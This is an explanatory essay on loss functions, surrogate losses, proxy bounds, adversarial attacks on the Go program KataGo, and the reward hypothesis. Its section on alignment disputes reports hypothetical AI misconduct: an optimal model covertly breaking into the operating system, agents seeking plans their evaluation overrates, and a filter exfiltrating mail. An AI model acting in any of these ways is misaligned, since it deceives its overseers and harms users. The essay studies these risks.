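# Training objectives and real tasks: whether every task has a loss function, and whether minimising it gives human-level performance

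## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. Engineers choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and run a training procedure that adjusts those numbers until the model does well on examples. To make this possible, someone has to define "does well" as a number, usually a loss. A loss function takes an output, often along with a correct answer for comparison, and returns a score, where lower is better. For a system that acts over many steps, as in a board game, engineers tend to reverse the sign and call it a reward function, and the model is trained to maximise its total reward.

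Training models to minimise a loss has worked on photographs, speech, games and text. This success suggests a general claim with two parts: that every task has a well-defined loss function, and that a model at the global optimum of that loss, the best value any model could reach, would do the task at least as well as people do. A person can accept either part and reject the other. Much of the confusion arises because people easily use "loss" in one sense for the first part and in another for the second.

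The task loss is how far a model falls short of what people want done, whether or not anyone can compute it during training. A proxy is a computable objective that stands in for the task loss. Almost everything engineers train on is a proxy, so the useful question is how far its optimum is from that of the task loss.

### What it takes for a loss to exist

For any task where people agree on a yes-or-no verdict of success, the loss can be defined as 1 minus success, so a successful output scores 0 and a failed one scores 1. The average loss is then the failure rate, and the global optimum is the lowest failure rate that anything could achieve. This works for proving a theorem and for negotiating a treaty that holds for fifty years. If existence means only that someone can define a loss, the first part of the claim, that every task has a loss function, is almost trivially true. The second part,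 that minimising the loss gives human-level performance, is almost trivially true as well. A person is one way of turning inputs into outputs, and the best possible way of doing so from the same inputs cannot fail more often than the person does, though knowing this doesn't help anyone build a system that does the task.

In a stricter sense, a loss exists only if someone can compute it from data that are possible to get. The treaty has no loss in this sense, because there is only one verdict on it, after fifty years. Lukas Finnveden (2021), in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, separates four sources of correct answers, and the optimum is harder to define with each one. The first is code, which can check who won a game of chess, so the meaning of "optimal" is unambiguous. The second is observation of the world, as when a model predicts what a camera will record. The third is people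 who label photographs. They stop labelling once training is over, so the optimum on a new photograph has to refer to what a labeller would have answered. The fourth is existing text, such as the text used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3, where there is no labeller to ask. The text on the internet is small compared with all the prompts a user could type, so defining the optimal continuation of an arbitrary prompt means imagining a process that would have written far more text than exists. Verifier's law, the conjecture that AI masters tasks more readily the easier they are to check, concerns this sense of existence.

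Even a computable loss may be useless for training, in which case engineers train on something else. If a new model fails at every attempt, every output scores 1, and there is no way to tell from the scores which change to the parameters would be an improvement. Ordinary classification error has a milder form of this defect, because a small change to the parameters usually flips no decisions and so leaves the error the same. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, note that even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, finding the one with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. The problem becomes easy when some linear classifier makes no errors.

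The serious disputes are over whether a loss can be computed and trained on, and over tasks where people disagree about what counts as success. For example, ten readers could vote on a funeral speech. The share of votes against it is a valid loss, but it measures failure to please those ten readers, and the mourners may want something different. For tasks with many steps, the matching claim is the reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that every goal amounts to collecting as much of some reward as possible.

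A loss can also pass all these tests and still belong to the wrong task. The essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* describes someone who wants a chess program that can beat any human, but trains a model to predict the next move in all recorded games, including amateur ones. The loss is definable, computable and easy to train on, but a model that minimised it would predict human moves as accurately as possible, including blunders. The example is weaker if the model also receives the players' ratings, since a good forecast of a grandmaster's move is a decent guide to good play. Even then, the loss doesn't reward moves that are better than the ones people made.

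### The training set and the population

The word "optimum" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the minimum of either of two losses. The population loss, L(f), is the average loss of a model f over all the situations from which the data come. Engineers cannot compute this, but they can compute the training-set loss, which is the average over the n examples they have. A model that memorised the answers to those n examples and guessed everywhere else would reach the global optimum of the training-set loss but be useless on new examples.

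Practical networks can fit their training data without learning anything that helps on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed this by replacing the labels in standard image sets with random ones, which left no relation between image and label to learn. With the training settings unchanged, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the fitting went quickly once it had started. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

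The same kinds of network, trained on the true labels, do well on new images. Two training runs can therefore both end near zero training loss, yet one produces a useful model and the other a useless one. Zhang and colleagues also examined regularisation, a set of methods meant to keep a model to simpler functions, and found it neither necessary nor sufficient by itself for good performance on new data. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the data is so often harmless. These results mean that "the optimum" in the two-part claim has to be the optimum of the population loss, which an engineer does not necessarily reach by driving the training loss to zero.

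### The best possible predictor, and surrogate losses

Even a model that minimises the population loss exactly will make errors if its inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose a spam filter receives only the subject line of each message, and 70% of messages with a particular subject line are spam. The best possible filter calls all of them spam and is wrong 30% of the time. Let η be the probability that a message is spam given what the filter receives. The lowest achievable error on such messages is the smaller of η and 1 − η, and the average of this quantity over all messages is the lowest error that any filter with the same inputs could have. A person who opens the message or recognises the sender may well do better. The second part of the claim can therefore fail even with the right loss and an exact optimum, because the human has more information.

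Since classification error is hard to train on directly, engineers use a surrogate loss, a proxy that they choose because it is easy to minimise and, ideally, has the same optimum. The logistic loss is the standard case. The filter gives each message a score a, positive for spam and negative for legitimate mail. The loss is log(1 + e^(−a)) if the message is spam and log(1 + e^a) if it is not. For the subject line above, the average loss is

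0.7 · log(1 + e^(−a)) + 0.3 · log(1 + e^a).

This is lowest at a = log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, where it equals 0.611 (with natural logarithms). The score is positive, so the filter calls the message spam, as the filter with the lowest error would. A score with the wrong sign gives an expected loss of at least log 2, or 0.693. Statisticians call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, at every η other than one half, a score with the wrong sign always has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses this definition.

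In 2006, Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe found a simple test for this property. It applies to convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, without separate dips. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) restates the test for a loss written as a function of the score in favour of the correct class. The surrogate passes if and only if this function has a well-defined slope at zero and that slope is negative. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 at zero, so it passes.

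The 2006 work also covers models that fall short of the optimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives the general form of the bound, in which some function ψ of the excess classification error is never larger than the excess surrogate loss. "Excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. A model with the lowest possible surrogate loss also has the lowest possible classification error, but the guarantee is fairly loose a short way from that optimum. For the logistic loss, ψ(t) is close to t²/2 when t is small, so an excess logistic loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the classification error is within about 14 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing that it is within about 1.4 points requires an excess logistic loss of 0.0001.

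The lowest values in this bound are taken over all functions, but a real model belongs to a limited class. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) points out that no comparably neat bound is available when the best classifier lies outside that class. Within a limited class, the model with the lowest logistic loss need not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

The logistic loss is a special case of the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what in fact happened. (A score of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of 0.7.) The log loss brings in a quantity that matters for every model that outputs probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the true distribution is P and the model's is Q, then

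KL(P‖Q) = the sum over outcomes of P · log(P/Q).

Suppose the filter gives the 70% subject line a 90% chance of being spam. The divergence is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. Adding this to the floor of 0.611 gives the filter's average log loss, 0.765. Average log loss is always the floor plus the divergence, and the floor is the same for every model, so minimising the population log loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence of the model from the truth. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping truth and forecast can change its value, in this case to 0.116. If a model gives probability zero to something that does happen, the divergence is infinite.

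Forecasts of 70% and 90% lead to the same decision about the message and the same 30% classification error, but they have different log losses. Whether that difference matters depends on what people wanted the filter for.

### How close a proxy has to be

To compare an optimum with people, one has to say which people. "Human-level performance" here means a task loss no higher than that of a named group working under stated conditions. Office workers with five seconds per message are one standard, and a security team with a minute per message is another. Without such a statement the phrase misleads, as Steven Byrnes (2022), in *Response to Blake Richards*, observes about "human-level machine intelligence": a system that fits the label might think a thousand times faster than a person and still lack a human sense of smell. (A model whose outputs nobody could tell from the group's own would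 seem to qualify automatically, an idea that lies behind much training on human text.)

Now let T be the task loss and P the proxy, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every model under consideration. Let p be the model with the lowest proxy loss and t the model with the lowest task loss. Then

- T(p) ≤ P(p) + e, because the two losses are close at p;
- P(p) ≤ P(t), because p has the lowest proxy loss;
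- P(t) ≤ T(t) + e, because the two losses are close at t.

Together these give T(p) ≤ T(t) + 2e, so the task loss at the proxy's optimum is within 2e of the best achievable. If e = 0.05, it is at most 0.10 above the best.

Suppose office workers misfile 12% of messages. If the best achievable error is 1%, the model that minimises the proxy misfiles at most 11%, so it is human-level. If the best achievable error is 5%, the model could misfile as many as 15%, so the guarantee doesn't show that it is human-level, though it may still be. The guarantee establishes human-level performance only if the best achievable loss is at least 2e below the human loss.

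The factor of two cannot be reduced. Suppose two models both have a proxy loss of 0.10, but one has a task loss of 0.05 and the other 0.15. Each proxy loss is within 0.05 of the task loss. Training on the proxy may produce either model, and the second has a task loss 0.10 higher than the first, which is twice the proxy's error.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin use the same argument with the training-set loss as the proxy and the population loss as the target. They split the shortfall into three terms that match the three steps above. The gap at t is harmless because t does not depend on the sample, so by the law of large numbers the gap closes with enough examples. The gap at p is harder to control because p was chosen using the training data, and a model's loss on the data used to choose it is a biased estimate of its loss on other data. With other proxies too, accuracy on average, or on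 the models that anyone happened to check, is of little use, because optimisation selects the model with the lowest proxy loss, and the proxy may be wrong about that model. Suppose a proxy is perfect for 999 models, each with a true loss of 0.10 or more, but gives a proxy loss of 0.05 to one further model whose true loss is 0.55. Minimising the proxy selects that last model, which is why the argument requires the proxy to be close to the target for every model considered.

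That demand is severe. On random labels, Zhang and colleagues' networks had a training error of zero and a population error of 90%, so for that class of models e is at least 0.9 and the guarantee is uninformative. The standard bound, which also covers real labels, has a similar problem. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For common networks this number grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers, and for networks with far more parameters than examples the bound exceeds 100% error. Networks trained on true labels often work anyway, which is possible because a guarantee of this kind states only a sufficient condition.

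Closeness alone is not enough for the inference either. The task loss has to average over the situations in which people will use the model, which may differ from those that supplied the data. These situations may even depend on the model. Finnveden describes predictions that influence the events they are about, where a forecaster might get its lowest loss from forecasts that make the world more predictable. The inputs also have to be sufficient. Otherwise, the best achievable loss is no lower than the human loss, as with the subject lines.

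Training also has to reach the optimum. If it stops at a proxy loss that is d above the lowest, the bound grows from 2e to 2e + d, and d is seldom known. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin report that several natural versions of the minimisation problem for neural networks are NP-hard, even where a perfect fit exists. An engineer can't read d off the training curve either. Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) point out in *Training Under Challenge* that a flat curve is compatible with a global optimum, a poor local one, and a model too limited for the job. They propose building rival models of the same class and scoring them on the same objective. If a rival has a lower loss, d is at least the difference. If none does, that proves little without a separate argument that the rivals covered every way to improve the model. In a test on an image network whose optimum they knew in advance, their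 calculated bounds came within a factor of 1.74 to 3.02 of the true gap. They still hold that any conclusion about the intended task needs its own evidence.

### Disputes about optima and about what a loss is for

People have argued over both parts of the claim mostly in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of a human mind. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, took a sceptical view in a 2022 podcast interview. He argued from the no-free-lunch theorem rather than from anything about loss functions themselves. Under this theorem, no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all possible tasks, and he concluded that a system good at literally everything cannot exist. He granted that "all possible tasks" includes many bizarre ones, that he had no proof for the tasks people care about, and that human-level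 generality is possible, since humans have it.

This does not refute the two-part claim, because the claim assigns each task its own loss, while the theorem concerns a single learner faced with all of them. Byrnes, in a reply to Richards, objects to the theorem's relevance on different grounds. He argues that folding proteins and directing traffic may have no skill in common, but that working out how to build a system for either job draws on much the same abilities.

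Byrnes notes that a learning algorithm can be pointed at almost anything. With one reward AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learns to win at chess, and with another it would learn to lose on purpose. But there is no theory for turning a description of what people want an AGI to do into a loss function that would make it try to do that. Nobody knows which loss would produce a system that tries to bring about human flourishing, or even one that is certain not to try to exterminate humanity. A commenter doubted that any well-defined loss would stay safe under unlimited optimisation. Byrnes would replace the commenter's "probably" with "maybe", and calls it an important open question. He is therefore claiming that the loss is unknown, which is weaker than claiming that it does not exist. In terms of the distinctions above, someone could define a loss here ("1 minus a good future"), but it is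 doubtful that anyone could compute it or train on it.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has defined a precise counterpart to the second part of the claim, that minimising the loss gives human-level performance. He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals, by which he means that the model is at least trying to do what we want. Replacing "aligned" with "human-level" gives something close to the original claim. The most important word in the definition is "every". Finnveden defends the idea for prediction tasks. He argues that a model that answers every science question correctly cannot work against its users, because any deviation would make one of its answers wrong.

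One objection is that many models can share the same optimal loss. Finnveden himself allows for cases in which several predictions are equally good, and in those cases knowing that a model performs optimally is not enough to determine what it does. A related objection is that a loss computed only from a model's answers does not measure what else the model does. If any optimal model were altered to break into the computer's operating system before giving the same answers, its loss would not change, so it would still be optimal. If this argument is right, hardly any loss that depends on outputs alone could meet Hubinger's definition, unless one restricts the models under consideration or counts the break-in as an output.

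The objection has less force for human-level performance than for safety. If the task loss also depends only on the answers, two models with identical answers do the task equally well. A problem arises when people want something that the answers do not show, such as a mail filter that does not copy their mail elsewhere. An employer would take this for granted with a human clerk and never think to list it as part of the task.

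Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, rejects the framing altogether. He argues that a loss function supplies a series of updates to a network, and that it does not have to express what we want or have an optimum we would like. He compares it to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats work as a step towards the trick, even though nobody wants lifted paws for their own sake and a dog that maximised them would be no use.

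Turner also thinks the search for a loss with a safe optimum is hopeless for capable agents that plan in the real world, because an agent that cares about its evaluations will look for plans that the evaluation overrates. He is 95% confident that such plans exist for any objective of this kind. He says nobody has managed to specify a safe objective even for making diamonds or putting a single strawberry on a plate.

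If Turner is right that a loss works like a chisel, a bad optimum does not show that the loss is bad to train on, because real training stops well short of the optimum and the route it takes matters. The random-label experiments partly support him, since there too the value of the loss did not determine what kind of model training produced. But his account gives up one guarantee without supplying another. He says himself that we still lack a way to predict and control how a network will generalise from the updates it receives.

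## Go, and which tasks a reward function can state

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is the best case for the two-part claim because the reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, directly measures the task, which is to win. The gap e between proxy and task is therefore zero. The remaining questions are what an optimal player would do and how close training comes to producing one.

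### Why no human could beat an optimal player

A policy is a rule for choosing a move in every position. We can see what an optimal policy can guarantee by working backwards from the end of the game, where the rules settle who has won. One move earlier, a position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a win, and losing otherwise. Repeating this step labels every position, back to the empty board. The process ends because most rule sets include a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. Because of this rule, a "position" here has to include the earlier positions of the game as well as the current stones. White usually gets compensation for moving second that includes half a point, which prevents draws.

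One colour can therefore force a win from the empty board, though nobody has proved which. With that colour an optimal policy wins every game. With the other it can lose, but only to an opponent who never lets the win slip. Let W(π, σ) be the probability that policy π beats policy σ when a coin toss decides the colours. An optimal policy π* then satisfies

W(π*, σ) ≥ ½ for every opponent σ.

The value of the game, the highest win probability that any policy can guarantee, is one half. Go is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, although in games with hidden information the optimal policy may have to choose some moves at random.

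"Every opponent" includes a world champion who has studied π* for years, so no human could expect to win more than half of their games against π*. But this guarantees only a minimum win rate. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so an optimal policy need not choose the move most likely to confuse a human. A professional who gives a beginner a large head start might win more often than some optimal policies would with the same handicap.

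The argument depends on features of Go that few tasks share. Go's rules are complete, so a program can check whether any move is legal and who has won, and nobody disputes the result. Nothing off the board affects the result, and the opponent can only place a stone or pass. A program can also play itself as often as its computing budget allows and get a correct reward after every game. This practice helps it reach the optimum, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

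The guarantee also depends on judging a policy by its result against the opponent it does worst against. If the reward were the average result against a fixed group of opponents, the optimal policy would be the one that best exploited that group's mistakes, and it could play very badly against anyone else.

### What self-play reaches

Nobody can carry out the backwards calculation on a full-size board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170, with roughly 250 possible moves at each turn. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) shows that a generalised version of the game, in which the input includes a compact description of the earlier play, is complete for exponential space. Any general method therefore needs memory that grows exponentially on the hardest cases. This rules out an efficient general method,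 but it does not prove that the ordinary board is unsolvable. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the evaluations of some opening lines have changed a lot since the 2024 edition even in 9-by-9 Go, though most lines rated as draws have stayed stable.

Go programs therefore rely on approximation. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, learned from 30 million positions in human expert games and then from games against itself. It beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead, uses these outputs to decide which continuations to explore. The amount of searching is measured in "visits", the number of positions the program examines before a move.

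After the network plays a game against itself, training shifts its move probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its win estimates towards the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, and reached superhuman strength in all three.

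Training therefore reduces a pair of prediction errors rather than the win-or-lose reward itself. These errors are averaged over positions that come up when the program plays itself, so a low average implies little about positions that seldom come up. The win rate in self-play does not show how far a policy is from the optimum either, because a policy playing against itself wins half its games however good or bad it is. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a policy with the zero-sum guarantee, but whether real self-play had come close was an open question until researchers searched for the opponent against which the trained policy did worst.

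### Opponents trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the numbers inside the network, and during games it could only place stones or pass. An adversary that lost every game would learn slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

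Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by leaving a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory. KataGo would pass as if the game were settled, and the adversary would pass too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, the stones stay on the board and KataGo gets no points for the empty territory around them. KataGo had trained under those rules, so the loss was genuine, but the example shows that even in Go the reward is the task only under a particular set of rules.

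The researchers then blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and trained a new adversary. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones before capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best humans. Even at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

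The adversary plays badly, and human amateurs beat it. It is close to the optimum of the reward "beat this copy of KataGo" but far below human level at Go, even though the reward is a win or a loss in both cases and only the opponent differs. With colours assigned by coin toss, an optimal player would win at least 50% of its games against any adversary, but KataGo won under 3%. Game theorists call a player's shortfall against the opponent that does best against it exploitability. If the games were split evenly between colours, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points at that level of search.

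A human can also carry out the attack without a computer choosing the moves. One author, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs. Whether KataGo is "superhuman" therefore depends on the opponent. It is far stronger than professionals playing their usual game, but it loses most of its games against a good player who knows about the cyclic attack.

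### Attempts to defend against them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

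Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to give KataGo more of this training, and they examined later versions that had received more than twice as much. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the defender. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. KataGo's developer suspected that a convolutional network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. The new network learned by playing against itself and won two of three games against professionals.

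All three defences failed against newly trained attackers. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits, and every row in the table uses far more search.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift", not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
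| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs because the superko rule forbids it. The defences partly worked, since the defender from the arms race usually beat every attacker it had already faced, and the separately trained attacker was almost harmless once the defender searched more. Defending against a known attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But the variants that defeated their defenders look nearly alike to a human, who can defend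 against all of them about equally easily, so the defenders had apparently learned particular rings without learning the general idea of a ring.

Having ruled out the convolutional network as the sole cause, the authors suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never learn what a different kind of opponent could do. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence that the network matters too. Alternating convolutional and transformer layers reduced the estimated chance of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 existing game records, and no attacker trained against the new network. Their full-size networks had also learned from human games, so the comparison cannot show whether self-play is to blame.

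The KataGo project added support for transformers in version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, and uploaded the first transformer networks to its public training run on 25 August. These networks are stronger and more efficient than the earlier ones, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that the change alone will remove the weakness.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, as reported in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. The match doesn't count against the zero-sum guarantee, because White almost certainly starts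 a two-stone game from a lost position, from which even an optimal player can't guarantee a win. Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when behind. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, in which risks that would be pointless against a perfect opponent can be the best chance of beating a human.

### The reward hypothesis

The rules of Go supply the reward, but for most other tasks engineers have to invent one. The reward hypothesis concerns whether they always can. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), stated it as the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

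David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, went further with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton in *Reward is enough* (2021). They argued that maximising a simple reward in a rich environment would be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is food. To get as much food as possible, it has to recognise nuts, control its limbs, plan where to bury its stores and remember where they are, so it develops all these abilities by pursuing a single reward.

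This argument for the second part of the claim, that the optimum brings human-level performance, is partly convincing. AlphaGo Zero learned good openings without a separate reward for them. But the argument describes what a maximiser would do and does not guarantee that training will produce one. KataGo had the right reward and an enormous amount of practice, yet it did not learn to recognise when a ring of its own stones was in danger. Nor does the argument help an engineer find the reward that expresses a particular task.

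### A task that no reward for single steps can state

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, depends only on the current situation, the action taken and perhaps the situation that follows. They counted a reward as expressing a task if all the acceptable policies, and no others, are optimal under it.

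Their simplest interesting counterexample has two situations and two actions, and the task is to act differently in the two situations. Suppose a security robot patrols a building once by day and once by night, taking either the left or the right route. Day and night alternate whatever the robot does. Its owner accepts left by day and right by night, or the reverse, but not the same route both times.

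Let r(day, left) be the reward for taking the left route by day, and so on for the other three combinations. Over its lifetime the robot collects the day reward D times and the night reward N times, where both numbers are positive and may count later patrols for less than earlier ones. "Left by day, right by night" has to beat "left both times", so

D · r(day, left) + N · r(night, right) > D · r(day, left) + N · r(night, left).

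The day terms cancel, which leaves r(night, right) > r(night, left). Similarly, "right by day, left by night" has to beat "right both times", so

D · r(day, right) + N · r(night, left) > D · r(day, right) + N · r(night, right).

The day terms cancel again, leaving r(night, left) > r(night, right). The two conditions contradict each other, so no reward of this kind exists. The best night route depends on the day route, but a Markov reward has to score the night route without reference to the day route.

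Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as a similar case. Such tasks are not rare, at least among random ones. The researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does.

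The result is consistent with the earlier observation that a loss exists wherever people agree on success. The owner can easily score a whole policy, with 1 if the routes differ and 0 if they don't, but cannot split that score into rewards for single patrols.

The counterexample is also less serious for the question of human-level performance than it looks. If the owner picks "left by day, right by night" and rewards the robot for each patrol that follows this plan, the robot will do the job perfectly, even though the reward misrepresents the owner's wishes by penalising an equally good alternative. The same method works for any single policy that someone can write down, but it was of no use for Go, because nobody could have written down the policy in advance.

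### Rewards with a memory, and several rewards at once

One solution is to let the reward depend on the past. For example, the owner could give the robot a reward of 1 whenever it takes a different route from its previous patrol. Because day and night alternate, a robot that gets this reward every time uses one route every day and the other every night, so the two acceptable policies are the only optimal ones. Equivalently, the owner could add the last route to the description of the current situation, which makes the reward Markov again. Go needs a similar addition because, under superko, the stones on the board don't determine which moves are legal.

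The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially. The robot only has to remember one route, but a reward that could depend on its whole history would have to distinguish 2^20, or about a million, sequences of routes after 20 patrols. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning.

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) keeps the rewards Markov but uses several at once, and an acceptable policy has to reach a minimum total on each. For the two-situation example he uses two rewards and weights each step at 0.9 times the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step totals 10. For the robot, the first reward is +1 for each right-hand patrol, with a minimum total of 2, and the second is −1 for each right-hand patrol, with a minimum total of −8. A robot that never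 goes right totals 0 and misses the first minimum. One that always goes right totals −10 on the second reward and misses that minimum. A robot that alternates totals about 5.3 or 4.7 on the first reward, depending on whether it goes right by day or by night, and the negative of that on the second, so it meets both minimums.

Miura proves that this always works when the policies involve no randomness, provided that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one in the situations it reaches. It may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The method can fail when policies are random. A robot that tosses a coin before every patrol has an expected right-hand total of 5 and passes both tests, although it often takes the same route by day and by night. No other choice of Markov rewards and minimums would exclude it. On average, the number of times it takes each route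 in each situation is exactly halfway between the numbers for the two acceptable policies, so its expected total for any Markov reward is halfway between theirs, and it reaches any minimum that they both reach.

### When a reward must exist, and what remains out of reach

Michael Bowling, John Martin, Abel and Will Dabney took the question from the other end in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) and asked what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to exist. They start from preferences between histories, including gambles over which history will occur, and give five axioms. Four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

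- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that might give X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These four are enough to give every complete history a number, but not to divide that number among the steps. The fifth axiom, temporal indifference, does this. Without discounting, it requires a person to be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either "step t, then future X" or "future Y" alone, and the other gives either "step t, then future Y" or "future X" alone. Write U for the value of a history. Indifference then means

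½ U(t, X) + ½ U(Y) = ½ U(t, Y) + ½ U(X),

which rearranges to U(t, X) − U(t, Y) = U(X) − U(Y). The advantage of one future over another is the same whatever step came before. (A discount can shrink the advantage but not reverse it.) The robot's owner violates this axiom, because a right-hand patrol at night is better after a left-hand day and worse after a right-hand one. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms have a matching Markov reward, and preferences that come from such a reward satisfy the axioms.

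Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on whether real goals satisfy the axioms, and some appear not to. For example, a car owner violates the continuity axiom if they would refuse even a tiny increase in the risk of killing a pedestrian, however much time it saved. Many people would say they hold this view, but few drive in a way that is consistent with it.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes three families of tasks, most of which no single Markov reward can express. In risk-sensitive tasks, the spread of results matters as well as the average. Suppose an agent collects coins, every coin turns up in the same situation, and the agent's owner prefers one coin for certain to an even chance of none or two. A Markov reward must give the same amount r for each coin. The expected reward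 is then r for the certain coin and ½ · 0 + ½ · 2r = r for the gamble, so the reward cannot express the owner's preference.

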